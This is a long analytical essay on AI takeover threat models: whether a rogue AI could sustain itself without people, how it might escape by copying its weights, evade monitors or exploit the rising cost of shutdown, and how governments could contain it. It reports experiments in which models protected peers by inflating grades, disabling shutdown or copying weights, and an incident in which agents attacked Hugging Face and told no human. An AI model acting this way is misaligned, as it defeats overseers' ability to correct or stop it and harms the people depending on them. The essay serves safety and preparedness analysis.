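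Cotra and Lee have both said what might change their minds. Cotra would expect AI to need people for longer if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines were not taking over more of the work of producing AI. She wants a detailed account of what people and machines each do at TSMC and in power production. Lee will watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost and how easily they can be repaired. If robots improved quickly but few of them were humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still did an essential part of the work.

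### Would killing everyone be suicide?

An AI that can't survive without people has a reason to keep them alive. Heninger makes this into an argument against the idea that a powerful AI would suddenly kill everyone in a world like today's:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to make sure that it achieves them.
2. To survive, it needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips.
3. People supply all of these.
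4. So an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself.

This argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but Heninger replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. Some long-term goals, however, do not require the AI to survive. An AI whose main goal was to stop people from ever doing something again would achieve it by killing everyone, even if the AI stopped running as a result.

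"Suicide" is also a little strong, because the AI might survive. Suppose it thought it had a 30 percent chance of surviving without people today, and would be sure to survive once it became self-sufficient in ten years. If people had a 5 percent chance each year of finding and stopping it, it would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, so it would do better to wait. If their chance were 15 percent a year, it would have only about a 20 percent chance of lasting that long, so it would do better to attack at once. Fear of a rival AI could also give it a reason to attack early. Heninger's argument is therefore most reassuring about an AI that thinks it can safely wait.

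How soon the AI would need new chips depends on how many it uses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it could keep running on equipment people left behind. He imagines an AI as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. The solar panels, which last about 30 years, would let the AI run without the grid. After a long time, it would learn to make chips itself, perhaps by drawing the patterns with a beam of electrons. That method is far too slow for most commercial production, but the machines it uses are much easier to build than those in the best factories.

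The AI's supply of chips might last about a century if it ran only a tenth of the chips it found and kept the rest as spares. If 9 percent of the running chips failed each year, it would use up 0.9 percent of the total each year. This assumes that stored chips would not deteriorate and that the robots could fit them. The calculation is a good answer to the claim that the AI would stop running within seven years because its chips would wear out.

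The robots are the weaker part of Byrnes's story. The original robots would wear out as they built new ones from scrap, and the new ones might be less reliable and less precise. Their numbers would grow only if each robot helped to make more than one new robot, on average, before it broke. At an average of 0.9, even a thousand robots would eventually dwindle to none. Nobody has shown that present robots could come close to replacing themselves this way. Byrnes's story also assumes a human-level AI that fits on one chip. It is therefore not a threat from the systems of 2026, but it would become more plausible with thousands of robots and much better software.

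An AI could reduce the risk by practising before it killed anyone. Heninger accepts that this would work, but says people could notice an AI running a chip factory or its own electric grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. This would be true if the AI practised in secret. But if Cotra is right about commercial pressure, companies will ask AI to learn these skills, and every successful test will look like progress. Governments could still watch how much of the supply chain works without people, but they would have to treat a profitable achievement as a warning.

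The AI could also persuade or force workers to keep it running until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks it would find it very hard to get all the necessary people to cooperate, since they live in many countries with different governments and beliefs. This seems right if the AI had to win over each of them. However, most workers in this supply chain never chose to support AI. They work for wages, and might continue if the AI controlled whoever paid them. Coercion would delay extinction while the AI still needed these people alive, but would not prevent it afterward.

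A superintelligence might not need robots or chip factories like ours. Cotra thinks it could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. We know this kind of growth is possible because bacteria can multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra finds it hard to call this path very unlikely, which is one reason her forecast is much earlier than Lee's. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades. No such technology exists, and bacteria do not run AI models, so we can infer little from this possibility about the next few years.

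These objections narrow Heninger's conclusion, but it is still important. The AI systems of 2026 could not survive if everyone suddenly died. Human-level AI might, with enough robots and preparation, and nobody can say with much confidence whether a superintelligence would.

### How many people would an AI need?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has made a careful count. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls, because AI could become much more dangerous long before the number reaches zero.

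If AI needed only thousands of people, it could perhaps get by with a small group that it had coerced or that had chosen to help. If one adult in a million volunteered, it would have about 5,000 people, which might be enough, though they would be almost useless to an AI that needed ten million workers. The volunteers would also need skills the AI could use, and would have to live in the right places or be willing to move.

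People's skills might matter less as AI improved. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population if they wore cameras and earpieces, so that the AI could see what they saw and tell them what to do. Millions of robots would do most of the work, and the people would handle the awkward tasks that remained. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people because the tasks are so scattered, and suggests tens of millions.

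Instructing workers through an earpiece would change who had power over the AI. If only a few hundred engineers can repair a certain machine, they can stop production by refusing to work, because the AI can't easily replace them. The AI can replace workers who refuse if untrained people can do the same repair by following its instructions. Each worker might therefore have less power over an AI that still needed ten million people than over one that needed a thousand experts.

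An AI could also need fewer people by running fewer copies. It could easily save some labour by closing data centres, which need technicians, but a chip factory needs most of its machines and specialists even if it makes very few chips. A rogue AI could save the most labour by using a stock of existing chips, as in Byrnes's story, and relying on people only for power and repairs. This would work for years, and during that time a small AI population may need far fewer people than Cotra's tens of millions.

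### Rulers can depend on their subjects

As long as AI needs people, it has a strong reason not to exterminate them, but it could still rule them. Kings depended on farmers for food, and slave owners depended on the people they enslaved. Cotra says that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while relying on people for important physical tasks. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also distinguishes between eliminating people, which would require machinery that works without them, and taking control, which would not.

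Such rule might not be unpleasant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people could permanently lose their influence over the future and still survive and prosper.

AI's dependence on people gives them something to bargain with, because they can refuse to work or cut the power. But workers often fail to use such leverage even against human employers, because each of them needs wages and a refusal achieves little unless many others join in. Lee hopes that people would not put up with a society in which an AI made all the important decisions and gave them instructions through an earpiece.

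An AI's need for people may not protect everyone from extermination either. An AI that needed only tens of millions of people, about 1 percent of humanity or less, would have no practical reason to keep the rest alive. It would actually need more, because engineers and miners depend on farmers, doctors and many others, but that number would also fall as machines took over their work.

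## Could either side eliminate the other?

An AI that needs people has a reason to spare at least some of them, but it might still be able to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, asked whether it could. RAND is an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Vermeer wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with an engineer and a mathematician, and he summarises their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

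The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people might be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as success, because the species might recover.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

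| Route | What the team concluded | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive | Too few warheads to reach everyone |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster climate change of the present kind | Not an extinction threat | People could move, even to the poles |
| Heating with much stronger greenhouse gases | Could make the whole planet uninhabitable | Hiding an enormous industry from international monitors |

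Nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team thinks that even if an AI fired them all, the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The stronger greenhouse gases worried the team more, because industry can already make them and they stay in the air for centuries. But an AI would need hundreds of millions of tonnes, which would be hard to make without anyone noticing.

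The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear war but not for every route to extinction. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

People's strongest protection is their numbers. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attacker would have to kill all but one in two million people to leave fewer than 4,000 alive out of 8 billion.

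The survivors' chances would also depend on where they lived. If the deaths were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor and a city of a million would have 100. Many survivors might never find anyone else. But if whole communities had shut themselves off in time, they would still have families, tools and people who knew how to farm. In 1918, American Samoa closed its harbour to influenza and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. An AI would have to find and attack such places one by one.

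### Four abilities

Vermeer's team says an AI would need four abilities to exterminate people:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further attacks after society had collapsed.

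The team believes an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four. The systems of 2026 lack at least the fourth, since they would soon stop running without human workers.

The first requirement may be too strict. The sailors on Mauritius wiped out the dodo without setting out to. An AI could likewise drive people to extinction by taking the land, water and energy they live on, without caring whether they died. It would need a vast industry of its own to do this everywhere, so the second and fourth requirements would still apply.

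The third requirement could also weaken with time, because an AI with enough capable robots would not have to persuade anyone. The four abilities are not independent either. A superintelligence that could run factories without people would probably be good at hiding and at taking over control systems too. If each ability had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, multiplying the chances would give one in 10,000 for all four, which would greatly understate the danger.

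### Losing control without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory disputes RAND's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main argument is that an AI could take control before trying to kill everyone, whereas RAND asks how an AI could kill people who are still resisting. An AI already in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, or give a few people a false reason to make weapons. Past genocides show that rulers can kill enormous numbers of people with simple technology. The group adds that such an AI would not have to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

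This is a good reply to RAND's practical obstacles. An AI that ran the world's governments could switch off the monitors that would detect a forbidden industry, and it could use every country's police and armies to search for isolated communities. However, it would first have to take control, which may be the hardest part, and then keep it. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of regaining power, the AI would have only a 37 percent chance of ruling for a century.

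A collapse that left survivors could also end human control. The Sociable, which covered the RAND study, says AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. If a disaster left 800,000 people alive and an AI still had working machines, the survivors would have no army and perhaps no government. Growing by 2 percent a year, they would take about 465 years to return to 8 billion. An AI that could maintain itself would have that time to build factories and weapons. People would therefore have lost control of their future, although RAND would be right to say they were not extinct.

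The same disaster would probably also destroy an AI that could not maintain itself, because its electricity would fail before the survivors had found one another. RAND's result is therefore fairly reassuring about the AI systems of 2026 and much less so about self-sufficient AI.

### An AI on machines people can list

People can eliminate an AI far more easily than an AI can eliminate people, as long as the AI runs only where its developer put it. Even if it runs in several data centres, the companies that operate them know where the machines are.

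For now, people seem to have the advantage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down.

An AI that expected a shutdown could try to copy its weights to machines elsewhere. The size of the file would give people some time. Sending GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would take about 47 minutes at one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited each outgoing connection to a hundredth of that speed, sending the file over one connection would take more than three days. The AI could split the file among many connections, so the limit would have to apply to their combined speed. The copy would also need suitable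 chips at the other end to run.

Companies have started to build emergency shutoffs for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It blocks the passwords and permissions an agent needs, and an operator can use it to stop a single request or a whole company's account. It should work well against an agent that depends on those permissions, but one that had stolen other passwords or permissions, or had copied itself to a stranger's computer, might keep running.

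In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. If an escaped copy of an AI was running on such a chip, people could stop it by letting the licence expire, even if they didn't know where the chip was. But every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part, and the designers would have to make existing versions of the technology more secure against determined attackers. Chips that don't need a licence would also keep working for years.

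### Copies on machines nobody has listed

Once copies of a rogue AI had spread to unknown machines, people would face the same problem as an AI hunting human survivors. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and people have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. They will probably miss about ten, and their chance of finding all 1,000 is about 0.004 percent. If the ten survivors doubled in number every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks.

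The real odds could be better or worse, because each copy's chances are not independent of the others'. A weakness that exposed one copy might expose all of them, but a hiding place nobody had thought of could protect hundreds.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into two steps. People first contain the AI by cutting off what it needs to operate, then remove the threat before restoring what they cut off. He lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power as the things a worldwide AI would depend on. The second step is harder if the AI resists, because it might leave dormant copies on many devices. If people restored the network too early, they would have to contain the AI again.

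He sorts the measures into three classes. In the mildest, people watch more closely, isolate particular systems or send another AI against the rogue one. In the middle class, governments shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the most severe, they shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher recommends a different approach when no AI is deliberately resisting, for example when many trading programs trigger one another faster than people can follow. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the activity, as a stock exchange halts trading after a sudden fall. Cutting the connections between the programs may be enough, because they are not trying to get around the breaker.

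### Three last resorts

Vermeer told the news site Vox that people suggest wild options for stopping an AI that has spread around the world as if they were workable. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he examines three drastic options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread or soon will, that it threatens people on a catastrophic scale, and that it can survive without human maintainers.

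One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where each would create an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer thinks this would make sense only if four assumptions were true:

1. The pulse would have to disable the machines the AI relied on. Buildings weaken it, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody could find out how well it worked without trying it.
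2. There would have to be enough suitable weapons. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions.
3. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, people would have crippled their own defences.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to believe that this was not an attack on them. It would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

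He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to just that data centre or region, which would do far less harm.

People could also try to shut down the internet so that the copies could no longer spread or coordinate. Vermeer looks at three ways of doing this, all of which are difficult because engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it are lost.

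Governments could order the companies that run the main networks to stop directing internet traffic. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at the same moment. Even then, a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

They could also shut down the internet's central directory, which turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. This seems more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run it are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But many computers keep their own copies of directory entries for about a day. People also need the directory only because they are bad at remembering long numbers, whereas an AI could remember the addresses and use them directly.

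Finally, they could disconnect the equipment itself. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Many companies also have private links, and satellites would still work. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest points would disrupt most traffic, but nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time.

None of these methods would destroy a single copy. People would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet. They would also have disrupted banks, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of much essential infrastructure.

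The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather processing power from many scattered devices.

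The hunters would be hard to control. They may lose to an unrestricted opponent if people restrict them too tightly, but they may soon go rogue too if people give them the same independence as the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative.

He suggests using the three in layers, with specialised AI first and nuclear weapons only when everything else has failed. He doubts that even all three would be enough and concludes that prevention is essential.

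His conclusion covers only the hardest case. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they would not work worldwide, although he says they are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. He also assumes that the AI does not need people. If people faced human-level copies that still needed technicians and electricity, they would have more time and could use less destructive methods.

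### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would have to know what was attacking it before it could choose among these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American decision-makers might respond. The researchers, including Vermeer, ran the same scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times with different groups. Their table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

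Each run lasted two hours. The participants played senior officials advising the president about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first half they learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible.

The second half was set a week later. The participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

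Uncertainty about who had attacked dominated the discussion because the best responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China was responsible, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

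A rogue AI could therefore gain a great deal even if everybody noticed its attack, as long as it left enough doubt about who was behind it. Two nuclear powers that suspected each other might spend the first week preparing for war while the agents kept spreading.

Participants found some measures that would help against any attacker. They wanted to better protect essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Private companies own most of the systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad.

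Communication was another problem. In one run, participants realised the agents had probably broken into much of the telephone and data network they would need to organise a defence. All four groups wanted a channel to China that the two governments had set up before the crisis. Those who discussed the public's role disagreed about whether to ask citizens to destroy suspicious machines, because citizens might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

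Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second half of the exercise. This is weak evidence about whether AI could win, because the researchers had written the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario. The exercise is better evidence that experienced officials thought the United States lacked the plans, and some of the equipment, they would want in such a crisis.

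### How quickly people noticed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows that the exercise's week of uncertainty was plausible. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably done it. Most of the agents' runs had ended by then, so this discovery did not stop the attack.

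This response was slow even though the agents were running in OpenAI's own test and OpenAI had records of their reasoning. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute stopped its misbehaving agents within an hour of an alert that month, because somebody was watching the network traffic.

Since then, according to Axios, OpenAI has had another AI read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which is a sensible default. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that claim after learning what the signs of the attack were.

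Thirty minutes is still long enough for AI agents to write 39,000 lines of code, at the peak rate of the agents that translated Bun. OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These would be faster, but a false alarm could stop important work before anyone had checked the alarm.

Monitoring can also consistently miss certain attacks. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If it had an even chance of catching an attack on each attempt, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten checks. The 20 misses suggest blind spots that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

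In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI says it also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The pause shows that a company can slow down after a scare. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone would order a real shutdown, because customers can keep using existing models while a company pauses the training of new ones.

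### Why shutdown costs more every year

Switching off an AI does little harm while people can still do its work. Suppose a hospital uses AI to order medicines, but its pharmacists check every order. If somebody switches off the AI, the pharmacists will be busy for a few days. Ten years later, the hospital may employ half as many pharmacists, none of whom has ever placed an order without AI. The supplier's warehouse may depend on the same model, so ordering by telephone would not work either. Switching off the AI could then leave patients without medicine.

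Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that as people build advanced AI into more essential services, its failures could disrupt them. A deliberate shutdown could disrupt many of the same services. Gruetzemacher expects his two more severe classes of response to cause extreme harm. Losing digital systems could be catastrophic for supply chains, and losing power could affect life support for billions of people.

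Higher costs also make leaders wait for stronger evidence. Suppose that a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and that a shutdown would certainly prevent it. A government that compares expected costs will order the shutdown when

chance of disaster × damage from disaster > cost of shutdown.

| Cost of shutdown | Chance of disaster at which shutdown becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% |
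| $50 billion | 5% |
| $300 billion | 30% |

If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, the required probability would double, to 60 percent in the last row. A rogue AI could therefore protect itself by becoming useful. If it could keep officials unsure for long enough, it would not have to defeat a shutdown. Governments might wait even longer than the calculation implies, because voters would feel the harm from a shutdown immediately and might never learn whether it had prevented anything.

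Extinction would be far worse than $1 trillion in damage, so even a small chance of it could justify an expensive shutdown. But officials would face many false alarms. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems already sends about 50 cases a week to a person, and no country could shut down its hospitals or banks that often.

Gruetzemacher proposes making a shutdown less harmful by preparing reserves of food and medicine and backup power in advance. If leaders know the harm will be manageable, they are more likely to act in time. He also thinks good preparation would make an AI less confident that a takeover would succeed, and so less likely to attempt one. This might deter an AI that weighed its chances carefully, but not one that was desperate or had misjudged them.

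Jackson (2026) likewise argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. The obstacle is cost. A hospital that keeps extra pharmacists for an emergency spends more than one that doesn't, and in most years the money will seem wasted.

Other preparations would make it harder for an AI to become so dangerous that people had to consider a shutdown. Gruetzemacher favours physical off switches at power stations that only people can operate, and locks that stop robots and vehicles from acting without a person's authorisation. These measures rely on physics and mathematics, so people would not have to outsmart a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* adds that defences which could stop a hostile superintelligence would also protect against a person or state using an obedient one to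 seize power. But these defences would have to work nearly everywhere, and a superintelligence could still try to persuade the people who control them.

### Scattered, and on the same grid

People and a widespread rogue AI would both be hard to eliminate because neither would be in one place, but they would recover very differently from a near-total defeat.

| | People | Copies of an AI |
|---|---|---|
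| Left after losing 99.99% | 800,000 out of 8 billion | 100 out of a million |
| Time to regain their numbers | About 465 years, growing 2% a year | About 13 weeks, doubling every week |
| During a long blackout | Many would die, but some would survive | All without their own power would stop, but their files could survive |

The 13-week figure depends on the remaining copies quickly finding chips and electricity, which people would be trying to keep from them. If a disaster had also stopped the chip factories, the copies could multiply only until they had used the machines that were left.

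People and AI would both depend on the same power grid for most purposes. An AI that destroyed the grid would stop most of its own copies, unless it had built a separate power supply. People could stop those copies by switching off the grid, but they would lose refrigeration, water pumps and hospitals.

People would have an important advantage in a blackout because they can live without electricity. About a billion people did so in 1800, so the species could survive a permanent loss of the grid, although most of today's population might not. A running AI would stop. Its stored weights would last for years without power, but somebody would have to restore the electricity and turn on a computer that held a copy before it could run again. People could decide whether to restart it if they knew which computers were safe to turn on. Otherwise, they might restart it accidentally by repairing the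 grid.

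## Who would be on which side, and would they fight?

A conflict would probably not be between all people and all AI systems. People would use other AI systems to hunt for copies of a rogue AI, and some people might help the rogue AI.

### People with AI on their side

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, Lee points out that someone playing against a chess program can run a second copy of it and make the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. People could likewise ask other AI systems for advice against a rogue one. Lee therefore thinks the question is whether the best AI would be dramatically cleverer than people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within months. Developers can also change a model's behaviour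 with new instructions or further training, so if one copy went rogue, they could probably set up other copies to help defend against it.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument earlier, when GPT-3 was a leading model, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. What they call a short-term AI produces something that people can judge when it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design. A long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman imagine a company with a human boss and AI engineers and advisers competing against a company run entirely by AI. They doubt that the company run by AI would have a large advantage.

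One of their reasons is that analytical skill seems to matter less in long-term decisions. In Swedish data on men's army entrance tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select by examination and company boards do not, so the scores may reflect how people get these jobs more than what the jobs require. The data also include nobody with superhuman ability.

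Their argument about training is better. Suppose an AI learns from a reward that comes only at the end of a plan. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan will reach the reward. The AI would have very few successes to learn from, and unlike a chess program, it could not go back and try again in the real world.

Barak and Edelman say that people would lose control only if a powerful AI with long-term goals existed and AI without such goals could not compete with it in several important fields. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second.

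Events since then have weakened their case a little. AI agents have progressed from tasks of half a minute to tasks of many hours, although that is still far from a strategy lasting years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, which is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, but they kept up the attack for days. An AI without long-term goals can therefore be dangerous, as Barak and Edelman accept, but it has less reason to keep fighting once its task is over.

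### When a second-best adviser is good enough

How much protection a rival AI gives depends on how fast AI improves. If time horizons double every four months, the agents of a company three months behind the leader can do tasks about 60 percent as long as the leader's agents can. If AI research sped up until time horizons doubled every month, the same delay would limit them to tasks one-eighth as long. Lee's "within a few months" is therefore reassuring at the present pace, but much less so if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

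People also need helpers they can trust. The investigation of the July attack was a small test of this. According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out roughly 5 percent of the activity. The investigators could not question the unreleased model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had little time and a huge number of records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, mostly Sol, to read them. This work would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices.

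AIs helping people in a conflict could mislead them without being disloyal. A footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* concerns an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a program, with a misleading description. The AI that analysed the incident failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to check, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on a message board had approved it. The investigators found no sign that either AI was lying or deliberately playing down the deception. People caught the mistake because they checked some of the work themselves, which would be harder in a larger and faster conflict.

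Even with equally good and loyal advisers, people could lose if attack were easier than defence. In computer security, defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own programs for weaknesses before anyone else sees the code and can send a repair that works on one machine to millions. Barak and Edelman hope that people with short-term AI could build far more software with mathematically proven security. This would also protect against human criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no AI ever rebelled.

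Disease is a harder case because an attacker would need to release it only once, while defenders might have to make and deliver billions of doses of vaccine. An equally clever AI adviser could speed up the vaccine's design much more than its delivery.

Advice also takes time to read. Barak and Edelman mention that a person and a chess program together used to beat programs playing alone, but that the person probably no longer helps. If the same happened in a conflict, people would be too slow to approve every defensive step and would have to let the defending AI act by itself. They would then depend even more on its loyalty.

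### Would AI systems side with one another?

Karnofsky thinks that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AI systems had different goals from people's and cooperated with each other. In that case, he writes in Cold Takes, the comparison that matters would be between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of humans. The AI systems that people had asked for help might be conspiring against them.

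Two AI systems from rival companies might both want to be free of retraining and shutdown, even if they agreed on nothing else. But if their goals conflicted, they would have to fight or bargain over the world after defeating people. Either could also gain by betraying the other early, because people could reward it with the money, machines and legal rights they still controlled. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty. The mob would win if everybody charged, but it fails if its members can't coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests making coordination harder for AI systems by building them to think in very different ways. Copies of one model would coordinate more easily, since they would probably share goals and could predict one another.

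Experiments show that models sometimes protect other models without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models. In one test, a model had to grade another AI's failing work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other AI's shutdown. In another, a model had to clear files off a server, including the other AI's weights. The models learned how well they had worked with the other AI in the past. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the weights elsewhere. They did this more often for an AI that had been cooperative, in up to 99 percent of cases. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) presents the results as a possible problem for businesses that use AI.

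A later experiment suggests that this behavior is not specific to other AIs. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study with five models. The general pattern held in most scenarios, though the sample was too small to confirm how strong it was, and one model's results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI.

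This makes a conspiracy of all AI against all people look less likely, and suggests that a model might protect people it has worked with. But an AI that inflates a colleague's grade would be a poor judge of whether to shut down a rogue AI. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they thought the shutdown was wrong. A refusal is also inconvenient, but the person in charge knows about it and can use something else.

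Models differ greatly in how often they report one another. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. About 29 percent mentioned the cheating in their final report. Telling them to expect an auditor raised this only to 31 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude models reported the peer in about 87 to 97 percent of cases, while the other models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Mixing models from several developers might therefore help people, since one informant can be enough to expose a plot. But a model that reports cheating on a task might still keep quiet about something it cared about more.

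Agents may also learn to keep quiet without any loyalty. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) studies a game in which several agents witness each unsafe task and any one of them can stop it by reporting. All the agents share one policy, as copies of a model do. Suppose that a team of five earns 10 points if the unsafe task goes ahead. Once the agents' expected penalties for silence add up to more than 10 points, the team does best if everyone reports. But if the agents begin by staying silent, they will learn to report only when the total exceeds 50 points. If each agent starts reporting one time in a hundred, the team loses its reward almost five times in a hundred but avoids only one-hundredth of the penalties. Below that threshold, occasional reporting therefore loses the team more points than it saves, so training returns the agents to silence. Developers could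 avoid this by starting with agents that already report, or by making the penalties much larger.

The July attack fits this worrying picture better than the Claude results do. A few agents had scruples. One decided not to take part and wrote, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Another, which had designed part of the attack, rejected a plan to trick people. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model*, a forum post about the investigation, claims that the agents unanimously decided not to tell a human. "Decided" may be too strong, since an agent that never thought of telling anyone would also have stayed silent. Either way, the agents that stayed out didn't warn anyone at OpenAI.

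These agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of test, and many of them faced impossible tasks. Their cooperation is good evidence that copies can act together against their operator's wishes, but much weaker evidence that models with different training, such as an American and a Chinese model, would do so.

### People who would side with an AI

People have never all been on the same side in a war, and a rogue AI could offer its allies a lot. Karnofsky imagines it promising to treat its helpers better once it is in charge, or making a deal with a government to defend some territory. A government that was losing a war might accept such help even if it knew the danger. A company might keep running an AI that behaved suspiciously because the AI earned most of its profits.

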